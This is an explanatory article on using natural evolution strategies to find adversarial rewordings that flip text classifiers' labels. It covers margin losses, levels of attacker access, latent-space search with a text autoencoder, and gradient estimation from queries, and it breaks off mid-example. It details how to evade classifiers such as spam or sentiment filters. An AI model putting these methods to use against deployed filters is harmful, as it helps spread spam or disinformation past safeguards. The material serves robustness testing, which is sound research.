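# Natural evolution strategies for finding adversarial texts against text classifiers

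## Adversarial text and what an attacker can observe

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as positive or negative for a restaurant review, or World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech for a news story. An adversarial text is a rewording that a human reader should label the same as the original but the classifier labels differently. Natural evolution strategies (NES) are one way to find such texts without access to the classifier's internals. These optimisation methods draw random samples from a probability distribution, score them, and shift the distribution towards the samples with better scores. Here the samples are rewordings of one original text, and the scores come from the classifier's output.

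That output often contains more than a label. A neural classifier typically computes one real number per label, the logit, and converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into class probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{i} e^{z_i}}$$

The class probabilities sum to one, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest probability. For a clearly favorable review, a sentiment classifier might return 0.9 for positive and 0.1 for negative.

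In *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, Moraffah and Liu (2024) attack a classifier that they built on the language model BERT and tested on Yelp reviews. In one positive review, a customer complained that good coffee is hard to find in the United States and then wrote "this is the best cappuccino I've had since Italy". The attack changed the ending to "this cappuccino is the finest I've had since Italy" and made similarly light changes to the complaint. The classifier's answer became negative, though a person would almost certainly still read the review as positive.

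The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls this an evasion attack: the attacker changes only the input to a classifier that has already been trained. Text was an early target, and NIST's short history of the field includes work from 2004 on getting past spam filters. Researchers build such attacks mainly to test classifiers against the worst inputs an adversary could choose and to check whether proposed defences work. Moraffah and Liu also list debugging and detecting bias as reasons, and acknowledge that the same methods could help someone spread disinformation.

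### The margin loss

A search goes much faster if the attacker can tell a near miss from a hopeless rewording. The margin loss puts a number on this. If $y$ is the correct label and $p_i(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to label $i$ for text $x$, then

$$L(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \ln p_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} \ln p_i(x)\right\}$$

The loss is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the most probable wrong label, or zero if the difference is negative. For the review with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is $\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.1 = 2.20$. If a rewording brings the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, the classifier still gives the correct label, but the loss drops to 0.20. At 0.4 and 0.6 the difference is negative, so the loss is 0 and the attack has succeeded. With more than two labels, only the most probable wrong one counts. For example, if the classifier gives a World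 story 0.5 for World and 0.3 for Business, with the other two labels sharing the rest, the loss is $\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.3 = 0.51$.

The loss comes from Carlini and Wagner's attack on image classifiers, where it is written in terms of logits. Logits are internal to the model, so *ZOO* (2017), which attacks image classifiers through queries alone, replaced them with log-probabilities. If the probabilities are exact, this doesn't change the loss, because the normalising sum in the softmax cancels, leaving $\ln p_y - \ln p_i = z_y - z_i$. Anyone who can see the class probabilities can therefore compute the differences between logits.

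The logarithm matters because a well-trained classifier tends to put nearly all its probability on one class. If a rewording lowers a two-label classifier's probability for the correct label from 0.999 to 0.99, the plain difference between the two probabilities falls only from 0.998 to 0.98, while the margin loss falls from 6.91 to 4.60. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) instead minimises the plain difference between two class scores. That difference equals the margin loss if the scores are logits, but if they are probabilities, it changes much less when the classifier is nearly certain.

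The cut-off at zero is also a choice. The loss is 0 whether the classifier gives the correct label 0.4 and a wrong label 0.6, or 0.01 and 0.99, so the search does not favor the more confident error. *ZOO* allows a lower cut-off, which makes the attack continue until the wrong label leads by a set margin. Moraffah and Liu keep the cut-off at zero and do not explore high-confidence errors.

### Four levels of access

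*Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) sorts attacks on text into four levels by the information the attacker can get from the classifier. The table applies these levels to three rewordings of the same positive review.

| Access | What the attacker gets | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.4 / 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Everything, including gradients | loss 2.20 | loss 0.20 | loss 0 |
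| Score-based | Class probabilities | loss 2.20 | loss 0.20 | loss 0 |
| Decision-based | Predicted label only | positive | positive | negative |
| Blind | No feedback | – | – | – |

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and can backpropagate through the network. One backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value, so the attacker learns which way to change each one.

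A score-based attacker cannot do this but can compute the loss for any text by submitting it, and so can rank two rewordings that both failed. The attacker can also find which words matter by changing or deleting each word in turn and recording how far the probability of the correct label drops. According to *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020), most score-based attacks on text first find the important words and then replace them with similar ones until the label changes.

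To an attacker who sees only the label, the first two rewordings in the table look identical, even though one of them is very nearly adversarial. A decision-based attacker therefore has to find a successful rewording by chance before learning anything about which direction to search. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, found successes by sampling variants in a slowly widening neighbourhood of the original until some changed the answer, then keeping the closest.

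A blind attacker either submits a paraphrase without testing it or prepares it on a substitute model first. Na, Choi and Lee (2025) used a substitute in *Q-FAKER*. They trained a surrogate classifier for the same task on different data, used its gradients to steer a text generator, and allowed themselves a single attempt per text. The attack succeeded on 54.6% of texts in one dataset of sensitive information but on only 0.7% in the Enron spam set. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) puts attacks through a substitute model in their own category, "transfer-based", because they assume access to training data. The label "black-box" covers every row below the white-box row, so readers may need to check which one a paper means.

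Researchers disagree about which row of the table is realistic. Moraffah and Liu call the score-based setting the most common in practice and point to Microsoft's Azure text service, which returns class probabilities. Na and colleagues think that outsiders can rarely see a model's output, because the model is usually part of a larger system, such as a spam filter, where the sender sees no probability and perhaps no label. Both kinds of product exist. Zang and colleagues attacked Azure as a score-based target and MeaningCloud, another commercial sentiment service, as a decision-based one. A provider can also round or withhold its probabilities, which moves the attacker to a lower row.

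### Why words are harder than pixels

An image reaches a classifier as a grid of numbers, and each number can change by a tiny amount. *ZOO* uses this to estimate gradients with no access to the model's internals. For input number $i$ it queries the classifier once with that number raised by $h = 0.0001$ and once with it lowered by the same amount, and computes

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

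where $f$ is the loss and $e_i$ is the vector with a one in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 such numbers, so a full gradient takes 536,406 queries. That is expensive, and *ZOO* updates small batches of pixel values to avoid paying it at every step, but the quantity it is estimating does exist.

A sentence can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. An attacker can replace "tasty" with "delicious" or leave it alone, and the replacement makes the class probabilities jump from one set of values to another with nothing in between. The loss therefore has no derivative with respect to the text, even for a white-box attacker. A white-box attacker does have the gradient with respect to the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*,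 point out that a step along this gradient may end at a vector that matches no word. The attacker can then pick the nearest real word, but that word may be some distance from the vector, and the gradient is only a good guide to the loss near the point where it was computed.

The other difficulty is measuring the distance between two texts. Belinkov and Glass write the general problem as finding the $x'$ that minimises $\lVert x - x' \rVert$ while the classifier's label for $x'$ differs from its label for $x$. The subtraction is straightforward for pixels, but it isn't clear what to subtract when $x$ and $x'$ are sentences. Zhao and colleagues add that noise can't be imperceptible in text, as it can in images. Anyone can see the edit, so a text attack can at most aim for one that doesn't change the reader's judgement.

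### Word-level and sentence-level attacks

Word-level attacks replace individual words and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. Singh and colleagues store each candidate as a list of positions and replacements. In their illustrative example, "green grapes are very tasty" becomes "green apples are highly tasty", which is stored as two swaps. The sentiment stays the same, but the fruit changes. The number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty replaceable words with ten candidates each, plus the option of leaving each word alone, give $11^{20}$, or about $7 \times 10^{20}$ texts. But the set of texts is finite, and a small move can always be defined as changing one more word.

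Sentence-level attacks rephrase the whole text. In one of Moraffah and Liu's examples, the headline and opening sentence of a sports item both report that Britain's riders had slipped down the standings. The attack merged the two into one sentence, and the classifier's label changed from Sports to World. One-for-one swaps could not produce that edit. A small step is also harder to define for paraphrases than for swaps, and this is the main problem a score-based search at this level has to solve.

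*Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) also lists character-level attacks, which change single letters, but Zang and colleagues consider these easy to repel. They also reported in 2020 that word-level attacks performed better overall, and they raised the fair concern that a rewritten sentence might no longer deserve its original label. The argument for still rewriting whole sentences is that this tests a different weakness. Moraffah and Liu describe word-level attacks as probing a classifier's sensitivity to word choice, and a classifier that handles synonyms could still fail when the sentence structure changes.

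### Measures of an attack

The attack success rate is the share of originally correctly classified texts for which the attack finds a misclassified version. Leaving out the other texts matters because a classifier may get many wrong even without an attack. Zang and colleagues report that Azure's accuracy on SST-2, a standard set of sentiment sentences, was only 71.61% before any attack. Other papers report accuracy under attack, which is easy to convert to a success rate. In Singh and colleagues' best result, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 5.8%. If the texts that were already misclassified stay misclassified, the attack succeeded on $(76.8 - 5.8)/76.8$, or 92%, of the originally correctly classified texts.

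A query is one text submitted to the attacked classifier, and an attack's efficiency is usually measured by the number of queries it makes per original text. Zang and colleagues cite a score-based attack that needed more than 2,000 queries on average. A success rate is hard to interpret without this number. When Na and colleagues capped every attack at ten queries, TextFooler, a well-known score-based word-level attack, had a success rate of 0% on the Enron set, because ten queries are barely enough to test which words matter.

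The remaining measures are about the quality of the text. Singh and colleagues report the percentage of words changed, which works for one-for-one swaps but is not much use for a paraphrase of a different length. Similarity scores fill the gap. The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) turns each text into a single vector, and the score measures how closely the two vectors align. BERTScore works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector that depends on its context. In the version that Moraffah and Liu use, each original token $i$ looks for its best match among the tokens $j$ of the new text:

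$$R = \sum_i w_i \max_j u_i^\top v_j$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the token vectors, and the weights $w_i$ sum to one and are larger for rarer tokens. Suppose the original is "good coffee", with weights 0.4 and 0.6, and the new text matches "good" with similarity 0.8 and "coffee" with similarity 1. The score is $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 1 = 0.92$. The sum runs over the original's tokens only, so extra words in the new text do not directly lower the score. There are also broader doubts about how well any such score tracks meaning.

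Perplexity measures fluency. A language model (GPT-2, in Moraffah and Liu's experiments) assigns a probability $q$ to each token given the ones before it, and the perplexity of a text with $n$ tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln q(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 100 means that each token was, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among 100 equally likely tokens. More natural-sounding text tends to have lower perplexity. A fluent sentence on a different subject from the original would also have low perplexity, so the value is only meaningful alongside a similarity score.

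## Representing adversarial texts as a distribution

Because a text can't change by a tiny amount, the margin loss $L(x)$ gives no slope to follow from one rewording $x$ to the next. One way round this is to stop looking for the single text with the lowest loss and look instead for a probability distribution whose samples have a low loss on average. This is the search distribution. If $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the attacker minimises the expected loss

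$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[L(x)] = \sum_x p_\theta(x)\,L(x)$$

where the sum runs over every text the distribution can produce.

Suppose a positive review has only three rewordings, with losses 2.20, 0.20 and 0, and the distribution gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then $J = 1.10 + 0.06 + 0 = 1.16$. Moving 0.1 of probability from the first rewording to the third lowers $J$ to 0.94, and moving 0.001 lowers it by 0.0022. The attacker can therefore take steps of any size in the probabilities, even though the texts are still discrete.

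The general argument is just as short. Each $L(x)$ in the sum is a fixed number, and only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = \sum_x L(x)\,\frac{\partial p_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta}$$

The right-hand side contains no derivative of $L$. In *Natural Evolution Strategies*, Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011) write the same objective as an integral over vectors, and in principle allow any distribution whose log-density is differentiable with respect to its parameters.

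Minimizing the expected loss $J$ is not quite equivalent to finding an adversarial text. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) distinguishes searching for one high-performing point from searching for a distribution that does well on average. An attacker needs only one misclassified text. The distribution above has an expected loss of 1.16, but each sample has a 20% chance of success, so twenty samples would contain at least one success about 99% of the time. A distribution whose samples all have a loss of 0.20 has a far better $J$ but never succeeds. The expected loss can therefore guide the search, but the attacker still has to check individual samples.

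The attacker fits a new distribution for each text, averaging the loss over different rewordings of that text. This differs from a universal perturbation, which is a single change meant to work on all inputs. Zhao and colleagues describe a universal attack on images, which looks for one noise vector that barely alters most images but sharply lowers the classifier's accuracy. Its objective has to average the loss over many images.

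### A Gaussian over latent vectors

To use this objective, the attacker needs a distribution that produces readable rewordings and has parameters that can change smoothly. Moraffah and Liu get one by moving the randomness out of the text. An encoder turns the original text into a latent vector $z_0$, a list of real numbers. The attack adds Gaussian noise to that vector, and a decoder turns the result back into text. With $D$ for the decoder, the expected loss becomes

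$$J(\mu, \sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu,\, \sigma^2 I)}\left[L\big(D(z_0 + \delta)\big)\right]$$

The mean $\mu$ sets the average displacement from the original's vector, and the spread $\sigma$ sets how widely the samples scatter around it.

Moraffah and Liu write their expectation over texts, which hides a convenience of this construction. The probability of one particular text is hard to compute, because it adds up the probability of every latent vector that decodes to it. The Gaussian's own density is a simple formula. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020), in *AdvFlow*, an attack on image classifiers, rewrite the expected loss as an average over Gaussian latent vectors passed through a fixed decoder, and the same step works for text. (NATTACK, an earlier image attack, also shifts a Gaussian, but maps its samples to pixels with a simple fixed function.)

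A one-dimensional example shows how the noise smooths the loss. Let the original text sit at $z_0 = 0$. Suppose every latent value below 1 decodes to a text with loss 2.20 and every value above 1 decodes to a misclassified text with loss 0. As a function of $z$, the loss is a step: flat everywhere except at 1, where it jumps. But if the attacker draws $z$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$,

$$J(\mu) = 2.20\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1 - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

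where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below the given value. With $\sigma = 1$, $J$ is 1.85 at $\mu = 0$, 1.52 at $\mu = 0.5$ and 1.10 at $\mu = 1$. It falls steadily even though the loss underneath is flat. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a sample from $\mu = 0$ would have to land ten standard deviations out to reach the other text, so in practice $J$ is flat too. The noise only helps if it is wide enough to reach texts with different losses.

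### How a variational autoencoder is trained

The encoder and decoder come from a variational autoencoder (VAE). For each text $x$, a VAE's encoder gives a Gaussian distribution over latent vectors, $q(z \mid x)$, rather than a single point. The decoder gives a probability $p(x \mid z)$ to each text, one token at a time, with each token depending on the earlier tokens and on $z$. There is also a prior $p(z)$, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension, which describes how latent vectors should be spread before anyone has seen a text. Training maximises

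$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\ln p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

which is a lower bound on the log-probability of the text. The first term rewards the decoder for giving the original text a high probability when it receives a vector drawn from the encoder's Gaussian. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalises the encoder for moving that Gaussian away from the prior. For one dimension with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2)$, which is zero only at $m = 0$ and $s = 1$.

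An attack needs both the reconstruction term and the KL penalty. If training rewarded reconstruction alone, the encoder could place each text at an isolated point with almost no spread, and the decoder would never be trained on the vectors in between. Noise added to $z_0$ might then decode to nonsense. The KL penalty makes the Gaussians of different texts overlap, so the decoder has to produce sensible text across the whole region, which is easier if texts that share a region are similar.

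The penalty can also dominate training. The encoder then gives every text the same Gaussian, and the decoder becomes an ordinary language model whose output does not depend on $z$. This happened to earlier text VAEs. In one comparison on the Penn Treebank, a standard set of English sentences, a small VAE with a common training schedule had no latent dimension that varied with the text. An attacker could not use such a decoder to search for adversarial texts, because every value of $\mu$ would produce the same distribution of texts and $J$ would be constant.

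That comparison comes from *Optimus* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2020), which presents OPTIMUS, the VAE that Moraffah and Liu use. Its encoder starts from the weights of BERT and its decoder from those of GPT-2. BERT computes a 768-number summary of the text, and a matrix converts this into the latent vector. OPTIMUS passes the latent vector to GPT-2 in two ways at once. It converts the vector into an extra memory vector for each of GPT-2's twelve layers, which the layer can attend to as if it were an earlier token. It also adds a transformed copy of the latent vector to every token embedding. Li and colleagues found that the memory vectors were much more effective than the additions to the embeddings, and that using both was slightly better still.

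They trained the joined model on about two million Wikipedia sentences of at most 64 tokens. To stop the decoder from ignoring the latent vector, they trained it in ten cycles. In each cycle, they kept the KL penalty off for the first half, raised it gradually over the next quarter, and held it at full strength for the rest. They also stopped penalising any dimension whose KL divergence had fallen below a threshold.

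Li and colleagues write the latent dimension only as $P$, but their results suggest it was 32 in the language-modelling experiments. OPTIMUS had 32 active dimensions on all four datasets, whatever the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 per dimension, the total KL divergence should settle near $32 \times 0.5 = 16$, and the measured totals run from 15.1 to 17.5. Moraffah and Liu fine-tuned OPTIMUS for one epoch on each dataset's training texts, but they don't give a latent size in their description of the implementation. If they also used 32, the attack has to learn 32 numbers for the mean, however long the text is.

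### A table of token probabilities

The other construction stays with the words. For each position $i$ in the text, the attacker keeps a row of probabilities $\pi_i(v)$, one for each token $v$ that could go there, and draws every position independently:

$$p_\pi(x) = \prod_i \pi_i(x_i)$$

Say a review has two replaceable words: "tasty", which could become "delicious", and "friendly", which could become "kind". The original has a loss of 2.20. Changing the first word alone gives 1.50, changing the second alone gives 1.20, and changing both gives 0. If $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities of the two replacements,

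$$J = 2.20(1-a)(1-b) + 1.50\,a(1-b) + 1.20\,(1-a)\,b$$

At $a = b = 0.5$ the expected loss is 1.225 and its derivative with respect to $a$ is $-0.95$, so "delicious" should become more likely. The smoothness comes directly from the probabilities, without a latent space. GBDA, a white-box attack, adjusts a table of such probabilities using the classifier's gradients. An attacker without gradients could use the cross-entropy method, which shifts the table towards the samples with the lowest losses.

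The table's rows correspond to fixed positions, so its samples are versions of the original with some tokens swapped. It could not merge the two sentences about Britain's cyclists into one, as Moraffah and Liu's attack did. Adding a blank token would allow deletions, but moving a clause from the end of a sentence to the beginning would require coordinated changes in nearly every row, which independent rows can't produce. If a table gives equal weight to "New" and "Los" in one position and to "York" and "Angeles" in the next, half of its samples name a city that doesn't exist. These mismatches disappear as the probabilities approach 0 or 1, but they can make the scores misleading early in the search. Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025), whose attack *SPARTA* paraphrases the queries given to image-segmentation models, object to GBDA because token substitutions limit how varied its paraphrases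 can be.

With a Gaussian over latent vectors, the decoder generates each text from start to finish instead of filling fixed positions, so length, word order and sentence boundaries can all change. The Gaussian also has fewer parameters. A latent mean might have 32 numbers, while a full table for a 20-token sentence has more than a million entries, because GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,260 tokens. Limiting each position to the original word and ten substitutes reduces the table to 220 entries.

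In return, the table gives control over individual tokens. If a row puts all its probability on the original token, that token stays. An attacker can therefore lock names, numbers and negations, and allow only approved synonyms elsewhere. A latent-space attack regenerates every word and depends on the autoencoder to correctly reproduce any that should stay the same.

### Does the decoder reproduce the original?

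Encoding a text and then decoding it without added noise should return the original text. AdvFlow guarantees this for images because its decoder is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that maps each image to exactly one latent vector and back. A text VAE has no such guarantee, and Li and colleagues' figures suggest that its reconstructions of long texts are far from exact.

In the training objective, the reconstruction loss is the negative log-probability of the original text given its latent vector. The average KL divergence is an upper limit on how much information the vector carries about the text. Their sum is the total information the model needs to specify the text, so the KL term's share of the sum is roughly the largest share of that information the vector can provide. The table uses the threshold of 0.5, which Li and colleagues consider a good compromise.

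| Dataset | KL divergence | Reconstruction loss | KL share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (short descriptions of scenes) | 16.35 | 22.14 | 42% |
| Penn Treebank (sentences) | 15.72 | 81.09 | 16% |
| Yahoo (longer texts) | 17.45 | 275.89 | 6% |
| Yelp (reviews) | 15.09 | 329.01 | 4% |

The vector holds about the same amount of information in every row, while the texts get longer. For a Yelp review, about 96% of the information has to come from GPT-2's general predictions of what is likely to come next. These may get the topic and tone right, but they can't recover most of the details. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the compact vector makes long or complex sentences difficult to represent. Moraffah and Liu fine-tuned their own copy, so their shares may differ, but they attacked classifiers of Yelp and IMDB reviews, the kind of text where the problem should be worst.

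Their ablation study is consistent with this. When they perturbed latent vectors without feedback from the classifier, the resulting texts had a Universal Sentence Encoder similarity to the originals of 0.66 on AG's News, which has short texts, but only 0.50 on IMDB. Similarity also fell for paraphrases (from 0.58 to 0.44) and for texts from a different kind of latent space (from 0.60 to 0.45), so the VAE does not fully explain the drop.

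### Do nearby vectors have similar meanings?

Microsoft Research (2020) describes OPTIMUS's latent space as "compact and smooth". Li and colleagues illustrate this smoothness by moving in ten equal steps from the vector for "children are looking for the water to be clear" to the vector for "there are two people playing soccer". Every intermediate sentence is readable, and neighbouring sentences resemble each other. The last two vectors decode to the same sentence, as in the step example above. But one step changes "children are looking at the water" to "the children are looking at a large group of people". Although that change is small for a generative model, it is large for a paraphrase.

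Zhao and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in the latent space of a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator to turn random vectors into realistic data while a second network, the critic, learns to tell the generator's output from real data. For text, their generator turned 100-dimensional Gaussian vectors into sentence codes, and a decoder turned the codes into sentences. A GAN has no encoder, so they trained a separate "inverter" to find the vector for an existing sentence. Their attack then looked for the nearest vector that changed the classifier's label:

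$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \lVert z - z_0 \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(G(z)) \neq F(x)$$

Here $F$ is the classifier's predicted label, $G$ is the generator together with the decoder, and $z_0$ is the vector for the original sentence $x$. A faster version of their search started with a wide radius, repeatedly narrowed it, and got similar results in about a quarter of the time.

They tested three classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. For the original sentence "The man is walking his dog", the attack found "The man is walking by the dog" against the weakest classifier, "The person is walking a dog" against the next, and "A man is winning a race" against the strongest. On average, the attack had to move 0.12 in latent space to change the answer of the weakest classifier (62% accurate) and 0.26 to change that of the strongest (89% accurate). In a small human study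 of 20 sentence pairs with four responses per question, 81% of answers rated the adversarial sentences for the middle classifier as similar to the originals, compared with 58% for the strongest.

Zhao and colleagues sensibly used this pattern to rank classifiers by robustness, but it is a problem for an attacker. They acknowledge that their method assumes small moves keep a sentence in its class. Attacks on better classifiers require larger moves, so the assumption is weakest against the classifiers most worth testing.

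The noise in Moraffah and Liu's attack is not especially small either, with $\sigma = 1$, the standard deviation of the prior. If encoded texts are spread roughly like the prior, the noise alone moves a vector about 70% of the typical distance between two unrelated texts, in any number of dimensions. They recognise that the expected margin loss does nothing to keep the meaning close to the original, so they add a penalty based on BERTScore.

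A more specific worry is that the attack may change a review's actual sentiment. Li and colleagues trained a small network to choose latent vectors for positive or negative Yelp sentences, and a separate classifier agreed with the intended label 99.8% of the time, so OPTIMUS's latent space represents sentiment well. An attack that reduces the expected loss moves in a direction that makes the classifier less sure a review is positive, and one such direction is towards reviews that really are less positive. A similarity penalty discourages this but doesn't rule it out, since changing one adjective can reverse a review's sentiment while leaving most of its token matches intact.

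Newer autoencoders may be better at placing paraphrases near each other. Zinkovich and colleagues use SONAR, a billion-parameter model trained partly on translation. That training should place sentences with the same meaning close together, even across languages. This is a more direct reason to expect paraphrases to be neighbours than OPTIMUS's training on reconstruction. The researchers still penalise distance from the original vector, and afterwards discard outputs that a language model does not accept as paraphrases or whose embeddings are too dissimilar. These precautions suggest that closeness in SONAR's space does not guarantee a paraphrase.

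### Is the decoded text fluent?

The evidence on fluency is better. On IMDB, the texts from Moraffah and Liu's attack had a GPT-2 perplexity of 98.6, against 116 to 238 for the five sentence-level attacks they compared it with. On Yelp, the figures were 109.8 against 162 to 265. This comparison is a little circular because the decoder started as GPT-2, so GPT-2 is likely to give its texts low perplexity. But LanguageTool, a separate grammar checker, also showed a smaller increase in errors than for any of the other attacks. In Zhao and colleagues' human study, people judged the sentences grammatical in 86% and 78% of answers for the two classifiers, even with a much older decoder.

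Fluency depends on a decoder that has learned from real language, and not every method of mapping latent vectors to text uses one. Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* that the choice of mapping strongly affects how natural the texts are.

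## How natural evolution strategies estimate the gradient

The gradient of the expected loss $J(\theta)$ is a sum over every text the search distribution can produce. A decoder can produce far more texts than anyone could submit to a classifier, so the attacker must estimate the sum from a small sample. NES rewrites the sum as an average over texts drawn from the search distribution.

### The score-function identity

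Written out, the sum is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_x L(x)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)$$

This isn't an average yet, because the weights $\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)$ add up to zero instead of one. Multiplying and dividing each term by $p_\theta(x)$ changes nothing but brings the probabilities back:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_x p_\theta(x)\,L(x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)}$$

By the chain rule, the fraction is the gradient of $\ln p_\theta(x)$. So

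$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_x p_\theta(x)\,L(x)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[L(x)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(x)\right]$$

The attacker can now draw $n$ samples, where $n$ is the population size, and average:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(x_i)$$

Each loss costs one query. The other factor costs none, because the attacker chose the distribution and knows its formula. Statisticians call $\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(x)$ the score, hence the name "score-function estimator". (This has nothing to do with the "score" in "score-based attack", which means the class probabilities.)

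The earlier review with two replaceable words makes a quick check. When each replacement has probability 0.5, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to $a$, the probability of "delicious", is $+2$ for texts that contain "delicious" and $-2$ for texts that keep "tasty". The four texts are equally likely, and their losses are 2.20 for the original, 1.50 with only "delicious", 1.20 with only "kind" and 0 with both. The average of loss times score is

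$$\tfrac{1}{4}(-2 \times 2.20 + 2 \times 1.50 - 2 \times 1.20 + 2 \times 0) = -0.95$$

which matches the derivative found directly from the formula for $J$.

*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) traces the identity to several groups in the 1960s, one of which was designing stable nuclear reactors. The identity is also called the "likelihood ratio method" and, in reinforcement learning, "REINFORCE". Wierstra and colleagues call it the "log-likelihood trick".

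For a continuous distribution, an integral replaces the sum, and the derivation has to move the gradient inside the integral. This is usually valid, but Mohamed and colleagues give an example where it fails. Take a uniform distribution between 0 and $\theta$, with the loss equal to $x$. The expected loss is $\theta/2$, so its derivative is $1/2$. The density is $1/\theta$, which makes the score $-1/\theta$, and the formula gives $-1/2$. The formula is wrong here because it leaves out the effect of $\theta$ on the edge of the distribution. The derivation holds for a Gaussian, which has no edge, if the decoder has a length limit. The decoder can then produce only finitely many texts, so the loss can't grow without bound.

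### The Gaussian case

Let $f(\delta)$ be the loss that results from adding the displacement $\delta$ to the original text's latent vector. The attacker draws $\delta = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Apart from a constant, the log-density of $\delta$ is $-\lVert \delta - \mu \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$. Its gradient with respect to the mean is $(\delta - \mu)/\sigma^2$, or simply $\varepsilon/\sigma$. Therefore

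$$\nabla_\mu J = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\right]$$

In each iteration, the attacker replaces the expectation with an average over $n$ samples and then moves the mean against the estimated gradient, $\mu \leftarrow \mu - \eta\,\hat g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each sample moves the mean away from itself in proportion to its loss, so on balance the mean moves towards the low-loss samples.

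This formula works even if $f$ has no slope. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the loss was 2.20 below 1 and 0 above it, so its derivative was zero everywhere except at the jump. With $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, the formula gives a gradient of $-0.53$, which is the slope of the smoothed curve $2.20\,\Phi(1 - \mu)$ at $\mu = 0$.

Mohamed and colleagues also describe the main alternative, the pathwise estimator. It differentiates the loss itself along the path from the random noise to the final value, and often has lower variance. To use it, an attacker would need the classifier's gradients and a workaround, such as Gumbel-softmax, for discrete tokens.

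### The decoder as part of the loss

Moraffah and Liu write their gradient in terms of the log-probability of the adversarial sentence, but their algorithm never computes that probability. It only draws Gaussian displacements and computes the losses of the decoded texts. The Gaussian formula requires nothing else, so the log-density in their implementation is presumably the Gaussian's.

This works because the attacker can treat the decoder $D$ as part of the function being evaluated, $f(\delta) = L\big(D(z_0 + \delta)\big)$, and average over displacements instead of texts. This step uses the law of the unconscious statistician, which gives the expected value of a quantity without requiring that quantity's distribution. The Gaussian is then the only distribution with parameters to learn, and the decoder's weights and token probabilities do not appear in the gradient.

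The same is true if the decoder picks its tokens at random, so that one latent vector can produce different texts. The joint log-probability of drawing a displacement $\delta$ and then a text $x$ is

$$\ln \mathcal{N}(\delta;\, \mu, \sigma^2 I) + \ln p(x \mid z_0 + \delta)$$

For a given $\delta$, the second term doesn't contain $\mu$, so its gradient with respect to $\mu$ is zero. The score is therefore still $\varepsilon/\sigma$. Random decoding makes the estimate noisier, since two samples with the same latent vector may have different losses, but it doesn't bias the estimate.

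Anything else that turns a latent vector into a number can go inside $f$. Moraffah and Liu add a BERTScore penalty to the margin loss without needing to backpropagate through BERTScore. An attacker could also assign a large loss to any text that drops a name or exceeds a length limit.

### A worked estimate

Suppose the latent space has one dimension, with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, and the attacker draws four samples:

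| $\varepsilon$ | Loss | Loss × $\varepsilon$ | (Loss − 0.75) × $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.480 | −0.420 |
| −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.500 | −0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.450 | −0.225 |
| −1.0 | 1.1 | −1.100 | −0.350 |
| **Average: 0.15** | **0.75** | **−0.1675** | **−0.280** |

The raw estimate is $-0.1675$. It is negative, so the mean should move to the right, where the two samples with the lower losses are. But its magnitude looks too small, because a straight line fitted through the four points has a slope of about $-0.33$.

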